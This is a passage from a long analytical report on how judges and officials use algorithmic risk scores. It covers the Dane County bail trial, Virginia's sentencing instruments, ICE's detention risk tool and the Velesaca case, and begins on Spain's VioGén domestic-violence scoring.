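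The other is that the bail decision itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to post, say, a small amount of cash. The other 95% would behave the same either way. If the printout changed 6 decisions in 100, and only 5% of the people affected would respond, it could change about 3 outcomes in 1,000. No trial of this size could detect an effect that small, and even a perfect score could have changed few outcomes.

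This second explanation is a problem for bail scoring in general, because knowing who is likely to miss court helps only if the commissioner can do something about it. Text-message reminders, which Dane County introduced during the same period, might help more than a better prediction would.

### How much one commissioner can tell us

The trial had thousands of defendants but, in effect, one decision maker. Hanson liked the instrument, helped plan the study and knew that researchers were watching. A commissioner who distrusted the PSA might have ignored it, and one with less time or confidence might have followed it uncritically. The margins of error account only for chance differences between defendants, so they don't show how another commissioner would react.

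Some evidence suggests that others would have reacted differently. Judges who later reviewed bail could consult the same printouts, but few did. Nicholas McNamara, one of those few, concentrated on the two scores and their inputs. Like Hanson, he paid little attention to the violence flag and the recommendation. He ignored the flag because he did not know how it was calculated.

Hanson also thought he became better at guessing the PSA score in cases without a printout. If he was right, the PSA influenced decisions in both halves of the trial, and the measured effect is smaller than the true one. Restricting the analysis to first arrests excludes cases where he might have remembered a person's earlier score, but it doesn't correct for his learning the general pattern of scores.

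*Experimental Evaluation* found suggestive differences by gender in the early data. The printout may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky, although gender is not one of the nine factors. Only about a fifth of the defendants were women, so this finding needs confirmation elsewhere.

### Who overrides well

Hanson departed from the PSA's recommendation in a quarter of the cases in which he saw it. Whether that is good depends on what he knew that the PSA did not take into account. Angelova and colleagues studied this question in another American city, where 62 judges overrode a different algorithm's bail recommendations. The decisions began in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the researchers could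 compare judges who had similar defendants.

Most of the 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm chose their exceptions no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

To find out how some judges beat the algorithm, the researchers collected facts from the case files that the algorithm did not use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, these judges found useful information in such facts. They were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well, though it may seem to suggest a risk of flight.

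Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, so this description of good judgment is tentative. It is still more useful than a general instruction to be sceptical. A court could use it by recording the reason for each override and then telling judges which of their reasons had any predictive value.

Angelova and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the Dane County trial, where the commissioner did better than the matrix, but the two studies measure different things. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues look at misconduct among people whom judges release, while the Dane County study also counts needless cash bail, on which the matrix did badly. The studies also involved different instruments, courts and judges.

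Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review research suggesting which errors judges make without a risk score. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Judges tended to release risky people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In a simulation, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates assume that judges follow the model. The Dane County trial suggests that they may not, and that a simple points scale may not be good enough to follow.

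A judge can also override for reasons unrelated to prediction, as the strategic use of scores in Esthappan's interviews suggests.

### The wider evidence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the trial alongside other research. The largest synthesis of effects on jailing that they cite is Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies. After courts adopted risk instruments, the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times the odds without them, and the odds of reoffending were 0.85 times. If a court had jailed 50 people in 100, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce that to about 39.

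Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, though 11 fewer people in 100 would be a large change if the instruments had caused it. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dane County shows how easily such studies can mislead. Around the time it adopted the PSA, the county also cut the wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, and police made substantial use of citations instead of arrests. A study that compared jail time before and after would have attributed the effects of all these changes to the PSA.

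Evidence on race is also limited. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little sign that instruments had widened racial and ethnic disparities, but few of the studies were of high quality. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found that, across 11 studies, bail instruments were generally about as accurate for one racial group as for another, although three studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour.

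Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign so far of over-reliance by judges. They add that in Virginia, where sentencing judges often depart from the score, its influence weakened over time. Their conclusion that the average effect is modest is well supported, since a judge who gives a signature bond in half of the cases where the printout recommends cash bail is not treating the recommendation as an order.

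Even a small effect can be unjustified. In the final Dane County data, the printout reduced signature bonds from 58% to 45% among people who scored 5 for new offences. If the PSA distinguished risk as poorly there as Danser and colleagues suspect, then 13 in every 100 people with that score had to find cash because of a score that was a poor guide to their risk. That would be over-reliance in the ordinary sense of giving advice more weight than it deserves, even though the commissioner read the file, heard the lawyers and often disagreed.

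Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that they did not search the literature exhaustively and that they covered mainly work in English from 2010 to 2025. The null result in Dane County may reflect the PSA more than scoring in general. They also call for studies that follow judges for longer, because how often officials override a score could change as they get used to it.

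## Virginia: sentencing judges who depart from the score

Virginia was the first American state to make risk assessment a formal part of sentencing, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*. Its records cover about two hundred judges, whereas the Dane County trial in effect tested one commissioner over two and a half years. Researchers can follow the Virginia judges from before the state introduced the scores until long after the scores had become familiar.

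In 1994 the state legislature abolished parole and required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders to lighter punishments. A new agency, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, designed an instrument to identify them. It later designed a second instrument, which allows longer sentences for sexual offences.

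### Two instruments with opposite purposes

Stevenson and Doleac (2019) describe both instruments in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a working paper later revised as Stevenson and Doleac (2024).

| | Nonviolent offences | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|
| Statewide since | July 2002 | July 2001 |
| Who gets a score | People convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud, with no violent convictions, for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison | People convicted of rape or sexual assault |
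| Predicted event | New felony conviction within three years of return to the community | Rearrest for a sexual offence or another crime against a person within five years of release |
| Items | Type of offence, additional offences, age, gender, work, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, earlier felony convictions, earlier adult incarcerations | Age, education, work, relationship with the victim, aggravated sexual battery, place of the offence, earlier arrests for crimes against a person, earlier incarceration, earlier mental health or drug treatment |
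| Cut-offs | One. Below it, the form recommends an alternative punishment | Three. Passing them raises the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300% |

In the nonviolent instrument, being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier adult incarcerations add 9. The commission set the cut-off so that the lowest-scoring 25% of people would fall below it, and raised it by three points in 2004. A 2013 revision dropped employment and marital status. By 2016, about 46% of the people scored were rated low risk, according to Garrett and Monahan.

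Virginia's guidelines recommend a range for each sentence, and judges who go outside it must give a written reason. The risk instruments widen that range. If the guidelines recommend prison for a woman convicted of fraud and she scores below the cut-off, the judge can comply by sending her to prison, giving her a shorter jail term or putting her on probation. If the recommended maximum for a man convicted of rape is 10 years, it rises to 15, 20 or 40 years depending on which cut-off his score passes, but the judge need not use the extra years. Unlike Kentucky's bail judges, Virginia's judges can ignore the instrument's recommendation without giving a reason.

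The judge sees a ticked or empty box on the cover sheet, just below the recommended sentence. The points are on a later page, and no page gives a probability of reoffending.

A defendant cannot easily challenge the use of the score either. In *Brooks v. Commonwealth* (2004), a man's risk score had lengthened his recommended sentence, and he appealed because the judge had considered that recommendation. Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld the sentence because the judge had full discretion over whether to follow the recommendation. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) objects that the court never asked how much the judge had relied on the score.

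### What the boxes changed

Stevenson and Doleac matched the commission's records of felony sentences with court records to find each defendant's race and gender. They first compared defendants just below and just above the nonviolent cut-off, who were alike in age, criminal record and recommended sentence. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In the 2023 appendix to the published article, the difference in sentence length is about 1.75 months, and the average sentence is just under 11 months.

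The instrument influenced the judges, but they often departed from its recommendations. They diverted only 44% of the people it recommended for diversion, and 16% of those it did not. Part of the gap between these rates would have existed without the instrument, because people with low scores tend to have shorter criminal records.

To estimate the net effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for a score with defendants who were not, before and after July 2002. Any change that affected all sentences would show up in both groups and cancel out. For nonviolent offences, neither the share of people locked up nor the average sentence changed detectably, but sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The legislature had wanted an instrument that could only reduce punishment,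 but judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason for a harsher sentence. The Dane County printout also shifted decisions in both directions without changing the average.

Under the instrument for sexual offences, people just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. Yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter overall, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points. Sentences for sexual assault got longer, as Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*. The score also changed the recommended sentence for sexual assault, but not for rape.

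Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient, because they could point to a second opinion if the man offended again. Several judges offered this theory in interviews. Judges have a practical reason to worry about blame, since Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each of them. Albright's explanation of what happened in Kentucky is similar, but Virginia's judges would have been relying on an empty box, not a recommendation of leniency. Judges may instead have concluded from the scores that these men were less dangerous than they had thought, although a score that only ranks people gives little basis for that. Sexual offences made up only about 3% of the felony cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

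### Why reoffending did not fall

Locking up riskier people and releasing safer ones should reduce crime even if the total number of prisoners stays the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no convincing evidence of such a reduction. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, and the estimate in their appendix is small enough to be due to chance.

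The comparison at the cut-off does not support one possible reason for this, that prison makes people more likely to offend afterwards and so cancels the benefit of holding them. People just above the cut-off, who got longer sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven.

The instrument also predicts poorly, with an AUC of 0.58. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more inputs, including race, and reached only 0.59. They attribute these low figures to the difficulty of ranking people who have all committed fairly similar, low-level offences. Judges who gave such a score limited weight were not obviously wrong.

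The remaining explanation is judges' leniency toward young defendants. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence. In the appendix's fullest comparison, young defendants' sentences were about 23% shorter. Youth is one of the best predictors of a new offence, so this leniency removes much of what a risk score could achieve.

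Stevenson and Doleac think judges did this on purpose. Criminal courts have long treated young people as less blameworthy because they are impulsive and easily led. A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to offend again and still think he deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old. If bail judges are also lenient with young defendants, studies that infer prediction errors from the release of high-risk people, such as Kleinberg and colleagues', may count some deliberate mercy as error.

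The data do not fully establish the judges' motives. After the instrument was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. The instrument gave no new information about youth to judges who already knew how risky young people were and had decided how far to excuse them. Some judges may have underestimated the risk before, and others may simply have followed the box, which was ticked less often for young defendants.

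### If judges had always complied

The appendix simulates what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation to divert. In the simplest version, everyone rated low risk avoids jail and prison, and everyone else gets the sentence the judge actually imposed. The share of people locked up falls by 19 percentage points, and sentences become about 40% shorter. In a more cautious version, low-risk people for whom the guidelines recommended prison go to jail for 12 months instead. The share locked up then falls by 7 percentage points, and sentences become about 12% shorter.

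Younger defendants would have gained less. In the simplest version, their chance of incarceration rises by 12 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but incarceration falls substantially overall. About 27% of eligible defendants were under 23, which implies that incarceration would have dropped by roughly 23 points for older defendants and 10 points for younger ones.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the published simulation predicts slightly higher reoffending, and they call it tentative. The simulation assumes that the people judges locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for locking up the ones they did, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

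Judges' overrides therefore eliminated much of the benefit the legislature wanted from the instrument. Whether those overrides were wrong depends on how one weighs fewer prisoners against somewhat more crime, a choice the legislature had left to the judge in each case.

### Differences by race

The nonviolent instrument does not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the gap.

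Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate one. Judges had sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the scores existed, so a score that was also unfavourable to them did not necessarily widen the gap. Judges did not correct for the score's disadvantage to Black defendants either. In their appendix, Stevenson and Doleac compared people with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, and found that Black defendants' sentences were about an eighth longer.

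In their 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac also looked separately at the judges whose sentences changed most at the cut-off. In those judges' courts, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because of the scores themselves and partly because judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores. These judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and Stevenson and Doleac treat the result as a warning that needs further study.

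Redesigning the formula may not be enough to remove such disparities, because judges choose when to follow it. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses the Virginia records to simulate an instrument designed to remain fair even when judges follow it only some of the time. The simulation assumes that judges would treat a new instrument as they treated the old one.

### A fading influence and a divided bench

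The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk people whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later.

If familiarity increased automation bias, the score's influence should have grown. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training and novelty initially drew attention to the instrument, or that judges tried it and did not find it useful. Judges may instead have learned to guess the scores, as the Dane County commissioner thought he had, and stopped looking at the box. The jump at the cut-off would then disappear even though the instrument still affected their thinking.

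Judges' own accounts suggest that many never paid the score much attention. Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018), in *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, surveyed judges across the state. Only half said they always or almost always considered the results of the nonviolent instrument, and 38% relied primarily on judicial experience. A strong majority agreed the risk of reoffending should matter in sentencing the defendants it covers, but most opposed having to explain in writing why they had refused a low-risk person an alternative punishment.

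*Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews in which some judges embraced the instrument, while others did not know what it was for or what evidence it was based on. Garrett and Monahan found that judges received almost no training on the subject. One judge told them that he gave the worksheets very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics."

Garrett and Monahan also counted sentences from 2016 and found that the share of low-risk people given alternative punishments ranged from 7% to 85% across individual judges. Judges with few cases can have extreme rates by chance, but the rates for whole judicial circuits still ranged from 22% to 67%. Some of this variation reflects which alternatives are available locally rather than judges' attitudes to statistics. Most judges in the survey called the local alternatives to prison inadequate at best,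 and courts in areas with more treatment services used alternatives more.

Not all of the departures were the judges' own decisions. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and in many of these the prosecution and defence had apparently agreed on a sentence. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the form, so the lawyers can use the score while they negotiate. A judge who approves the deal may be accepting the lawyers' decision to ignore the score.

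With those limits, Virginia is good evidence that a recommendation on the cover sheet need not become the decision in practice, at least where ignoring it takes no effort. It does not rule out automation bias, because a judge who follows only 44% of recommendations may still follow some without reading the file, and court records cannot show which ones.

### Selective adherence or different priorities?

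Judges who practice selective adherence could also depart often from a score without exercising good judgment. The exceptions judges made for white defendants fit this description, but the records do not show what each judge believed before seeing the score. Researchers can control more of the case in an experiment.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave each of 340 judges one of four versions of a case. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and the file either included risk information or did not. According to Palo Alto University's summary, the risk information led judges to sentence the poor defendant more severely and the affluent defendant more leniently.

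The result could reflect selective adherence, if judges who associate poverty with crime take a risk assessment as confirmation when the defendant is poor and as reassurance when he is not. It could also plausibly arise because hardship can make a person seem both less blameworthy and more likely to reoffend. Virginia's judges were somewhat more lenient to unemployed people than to others with the same score, which suggests that hardship can count in a defendant's favour. If risk information leads judges to think more about danger and less about blame, as Green and Chen's work suggests it can, a poor defendant would lose that advantage, while an affluent one would benefit from seeming safe. That would explain both halves of the result without selective adherence. Under either explanation, the information widened the gap between rich and poor defendants, although the judges were deciding an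 invented case.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested automation bias and selective adherence. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more inclined to follow the algorithm. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people may still defer too much to advice of any kind.

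In the second experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, this selective adherence is a real tendency that officials can resist, at least for a while. But the result may also mean that the tendency is weaker in officials than in the public.

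## US immigration detention: a risk tool that stopped recommending release

Unlike Virginia's judges, who could ignore a score without answering to a superior, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) do answer to superiors. ICE arrests and deports immigrants inside the United States. In January 2013 its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), launched a nationwide program called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA). It advises officers whether to detain the people they arrest until an immigration court decides whether to deport them. The program stopped recommending bond in 2015 and release in 2017. Officers in New York then almost stopped choosing either, although they still had the legal power to do so.

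### How the program reached a recommendation

Evans and Koulish (2020) describe the RCA in *Manipulating Risk*, using documents they obtained through freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit. An officer interviews the arrested person and enters the answers, while the software takes much of the criminal record from an FBI database. One part of the program checks for reasons detention would be unusually harmful, such as pregnancy or serious illness. Another checks whether the law requires detention regardless of risk, as it does after certain convictions. The other two add up points for danger to the public and for the risk of absconding, and convert each total into a rating of low, medium or high.

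*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that the ratings together originally led to one of four outputs: release, sometimes under supervision; detention with the option of paying a bond; detention without bond; or referral to a supervisor. The officer had to record whether they agreed with the recommendation, but had to give reasons only if they disagreed. A supervisor then made the final decision, so two people could override the program in every case.

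Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the factors and their weights, and DHS produced none. It is therefore unknown how often people rated "low" absconded or committed crimes. The ratings moved further from prediction in February 2015, when DHS dropped many of the flight-risk factors, such as community ties, and gave most weight to the date of entry. As a result, recent arrivals could no longer get a low flight-risk rating. The change matched President Obama's new deportation priorities.

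### The weeks before a hearing

ICE decides whether to detain or release a person within 48 hours of arrest. The detainee can ask an immigration judge to make a new decision, but that often takes weeks or months. Judge Alvin Hellerstein's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) describes the case of Abraham Uzategui, a Peruvian who lived in New York with his wife and daughters. Local police charged him with petty theft, and ICE arrested him on 18 February 2020. He first saw an immigration judge two weeks later, and had until 9 April to prepare a bond request with a lawyer.

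Evans and Koulish report that ICE withholds the RCA's result from immigration judges, lawyers and detainees. Judges therefore cannot defer to the recommendation, but lawyers also cannot point out that the program rated a client as low risk. By the time of the hearing, the client may already have spent weeks in jail because of the recommendation.

### Rejecting release, accepting detention

Before the 2017 change, ICE officers overrode the RCA's recommendations to release well over half of the time and virtually never overrode its recommendations to detain, according to Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. The Dane County commissioner, by contrast, mostly rejected the stricter advice.

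In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied ICE decisions from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers disagreed with low-risk ratings more often than with high-risk ones, a pattern the researchers call a punitive bias. Selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it matches one's existing view, would produce the same pattern in officers who already favoured detention, but nobody recorded the officers' views before they saw the tool's output.

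Koulish and Evans analysed 33,413 New York cases from 2013 to 2019. Among people rated a low danger to the public, supervisors overrode about 15% of the program's recommendations in February 2017, the month after Donald Trump took office, and almost 40% in May. The rate dropped in June, when the program stopped recommending release. These rates are probably lower than Hausman's because the group includes people the program recommended detaining as flight risks.

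ICE used the override rate to judge how well the program worked, which gave the designers a reason to match its recommendations to what staff already did. Suppose the program recommends release for 100 people and supervisors detain 60 of them, an override rate of 60%. If the designers change all 100 recommendations to detention and supervisors make the same decisions as before, the rate falls to 40%.

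Evans and Koulish found that the tool's designers had made similar changes well before 2017, moving some offences from low to medium risk and leaving more cases to supervisors. In its training materials, ICE had also told supervisors from the start to override the program where it conflicted with local detention policy.

### Two options disappear

The RCA stopped recommending bond in February 2015. The New York office offered bond to 559 of the 3,920 people it did not release outright in 2014 (14%), 45 of 1,926 in 2015 and one of 1,525 in 2016. Some other totals in Koulish and Evans's report conflict with each other, but its count of 1,722 bonds over the whole period is one fewer than the count a court received in a lawsuit against the office.

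On 5 June 2017 ICE removed release from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. DHS said the change was meant to align the tool with Trump's executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The same update changed the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

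Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the update. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule those who did. Changes in arrests and politics during 2017 are unlikely to have caused a sudden drop on the date of the update. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new flight-risk scores from that of the missing release option, whereas Albright could partly separate the effects of the risk category and the recommendation in Kentucky.

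A recommendation that is almost always the same provides almost no information about the individual detainee. Nobody could have learned from it that a detainee was dangerous, especially when the same program had rated him low on both kinds of risk.

### *Velesaca v. Decker*

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organization, sued ICE, claiming that its New York office had an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed ICE's data for the plaintiffs. The table shows the final decisions for people whom the RCA rated low risk for both danger and flight.

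| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Offered bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

The plaintiffs' summary, NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, compares release rates of 47% and 3% for people rated low on both risks, but only the first figure includes bonds. Counting bonds in both figures, the rate fell from 47% to 4%. This group made up only about 6% of the New York cases, but the share of all arrested people who got release or bond also fell, from 29% to under 2%.

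The first column combines two periods with quite different release rates. According to Koulish and Evans, the office released 50–70% of people with two low ratings before February 2015 and 30–40% afterward. It released less than 5% under the versions of the program that ICE used from June 2017. Much of the decline therefore came before the release option disappeared.

ICE denied having such a policy. A deputy director of the New York office told the court that staff considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or a pending charge. ICE's lawyers also pointed out that staff were departing from the RCA's recommendations more often.

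Hellerstein replied that more frequent overrides did not explain why refusals had risen so sharply. ICE had not claimed that the people it arrested before 2017 had cleaner records, and the evidence indicated that it was now arresting more people with no criminal background.

Both sides accepted that the law required an individual decision, so the judge did not have to decide whether the software had caused the refusals. He found that the plaintiffs would probably prove that a no-release policy existed, even though a human supervisor had made every final decision. European limits on automated decisions raise a similar question about how much human approval should count. The judge's injunction of 31 March 2020 barred the New York office from using stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. It did not order ICE to restore the release option.

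ICE appealed and then withdrew the appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The parties settled in 2022. The settlement required ICE to consider release in every covered case, document each assessment and train its officers on the terms, according to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

From March 2022 to February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%, Newsday reports. In 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE had broken the settlement, ordered the agency to draw up a compliance plan, and extended the monitoring. The training and paperwork had made no visible difference, but the training covered the officers' legal duties rather than how to use a risk score.

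It is unclear whether the RCA can now recommend release again, or how much weight officers give it. In July 2025 ICE issued a memo that eliminated bond hearings for many undocumented immigrants, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and litigation followed. A low risk rating is unlikely to be much use to the people the memo covers.

### Deference to a tool or to an institution

If officers over-relied on the RCA, they detained people they would have released after weighing the file themselves. The sudden fall in releases in June 2017 fits this explanation, as does the disappearance of bond, which the New York office had been offering to hundreds of people a year.

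Evans and Koulish also found a plain error in the program. It marked some people with removal charges related to domestic violence or protection orders for mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention statute. An officer who accepted that result made a commission error that they could have avoided by checking the statute. But general trust in software cannot explain why officers rejected most of the program's release recommendations.

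Obedience to policy explains that difference better. In February 2017 the head of DHS told staff to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of risk. Supervisors overrode the tool more often over the next three months, before the software changed. Officers answer to those supervisors, and Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may be why officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. On this view, officers treated the June update as an instruction from management. Releases stayed rare from 2022 to early 2025, almost entirely under President Joe Biden, so the New York office's own habits may have mattered more than Trump's order.

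Another possible explanation is that ICE adjusted the program to match what staff had already decided. Koulish and Calvo describe how officers' dissent contributed to more punitive scoring rules, and overrides surged in the spring of 2017, just before ICE removed the release option. This would explain why agreement rose after June even if staff did not rely on the program, but it would not explain Hausman's result, because a program that merely copied existing practice would have left the release rate unchanged.

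The evidence best supports a combination of obedience and adjustment. Political pressure increased the overrides, ICE changed the program to match the new policy, and the changed program then led some of the officers who had still been releasing people to favor detention. Over-reliance may have contributed, but the data cannot distinguish an officer who never opened the file from one who read it, saw little risk and expected the supervisor to refuse release. Training in the weaknesses of risk scores might help the first officer, but the second would need a different supervisor or policy.

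To separate these explanations, researchers would need cases in which the program's recommendation conflicts with what the institution wants. A software fault like the one in Allegheny County could provide them. If the RCA mistakenly recommended release while management wanted detention, an officer obeying management would override the recommendation, while an officer with automation bias would follow it. It would also help if some offices received the new policy a month before the new software, because researchers could then see which of the two reduced releases.

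It is easier to test whether the designers adjusted the program to match officers' decisions. Officers could record a provisional decision before seeing the program's recommendation. If the decisions recorded before an update already matched the recommendations the program made after it, the designers were adjusting the program to fit the officers. Internal emails about why the designers changed each threshold would also be evidence.

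Hiding the recommendation in a random half of cases would measure how much officers rely on it, but not whether they are deferring to the software or to the managers behind it. An experiment could separate the two by giving officers identical advice, attributed to a statistical program in some cases and to headquarters in others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made a similar comparison between an algorithm and a human expert. If officers followed headquarters more often than the program, they would be deferring mainly to the institution.

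## Spain: domestic violence scores that officers rarely change

Spanish police use a risk score to decide how closely to protect a woman who has reported a violent partner or ex-partner, so a score that is too low can leave her in danger. Most of the instruments described so far instead help officials decide how much to restrict the freedom of a person who might offend. The Interior Ministry launched the Spanish system, VioGén, in July 2007. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, and by January 2025 they had made more than seven million assessments with it.

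Officers can change the software's rating, but according to a much-quoted figure, they leave it alone about 95% of the time. The rating then goes to the judge who decides whether to issue a restraining order.

### From the interview to the patrol

*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry, describes the form that police adopted in 2016. An officer answers 39 yes-or-no items about the violence so far, the man, the woman's circumstances and how much danger she thinks she is in. The answers come from the woman and, where possible, from the man, witnesses and experts' reports.

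The software adds up weighted points. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, an outside audit by an organization that studies the social effects of technology, describes how the developers set the weights. They took 3,907 women who had reported a man in autumn 2015, followed them until the end of April 2016, and measured how strongly each item was associated with a new attack. They then doubled the weights of twelve items that experts linked to killings, such as death threats and serious sexual violence, and gave a thirteenth, mental disorder in the man, a fixed 3 points. Weighting the items raised the AUC by only about 0.02.

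The total places the woman in one of five risk categories, each with its own compulsory police measures.

| Level | Points (2016 form) | Compulsory measures include | Next assessment | Share of active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk detected | up to 9.4 | The same help as for anyone who reports a crime | – | 45.3% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | A 24-hour contact number, occasional calls | 60 days | 41.8% |
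| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | Occasional checks at her home and workplace | 30 days | 12.0% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | Frequent checks, a request for electronic tracking of the man | 7 days | 0.8% |
| Extreme | over 45.3 | A permanent guard for her, close monitoring of him | 72 hours | 0.02% |

The developers set the lowest cut-off to miss few repeat attacks, even if it produced many false alarms. They also wanted the size of each group to match the resources police had for protection. The line between "low" and "medium" therefore depends partly on how many patrols Spain has available, which a judge could not guess from the label.

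The police send the rating to the court and the prosecutor with a report on the main risk indicators, and the judge is free to ignore the rating. For the police, the rating is in practice close to a decision, because it determines the measures they take unless an officer changes it.

### What the score predicts

In 2017, the developers reported AUCs between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). These are similar to or slightly better than the AUCs of the American bail instruments. González Álvarez and colleagues describe a check on 7,147 new cases from late 2016, in which the form again predicted repeat attacks and serious violence.

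All these women had police protection that depended on their rating, which complicates the results, as the ministry acknowledges in its book. Suppose that 40 of 100 women rated "high" would be attacked again if the police did nothing, and that patrols prevent half of those attacks. The records will show 20 attacks, and the form will look less accurate than it was.

Juan José López Ossorio, who co-wrote the book and is the ministry's head of research on gender violence, says that further violence becomes much less likely once a woman has reported the man and is under police protection. He may well be right, although it would be unethical to test this by withholding protection from a comparison group. But even if protection works, that doesn't show that the score gives the most protection to the women who need it most.

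Killings are much harder to predict than repeat attacks because they are so rare. López Ossorio puts the chance that a man will kill a woman who has reported him at about one in ten thousand, which is ten in every 100,000 women. Suppose an excellent instrument rated 13,000 of those women "medium" or above, including eight of the ten who would be killed. The other two would have lower ratings, and more than 99.9% of the women with higher ratings would survive.

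The real record was worse than this, at least in the early years. In 2014, the newspaper El Mundo published a leaked document from Spain's judicial council about the women killed that year who had previously reported their killer. Of those 15 women, 14 had one of the two lowest ratings. That is about the number to expect if the ratings were unrelated to killings, because 94% of all active cases in 2015 had one of those two ratings, by Eticas' count. Such figures therefore don't prove that low ratings are dangerous, as critics claim, but the form used at the time seems to have done little to identify the women who would be killed. Fifteen cases are very few, though, and protection may have saved some women with higher ratings.

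In March 2019, the ministry added a separate calculation for the risk of a killing. It can raise the woman's risk level automatically and mark her file as a case "of special relevance" for the judge.

### Where the 95% comes from

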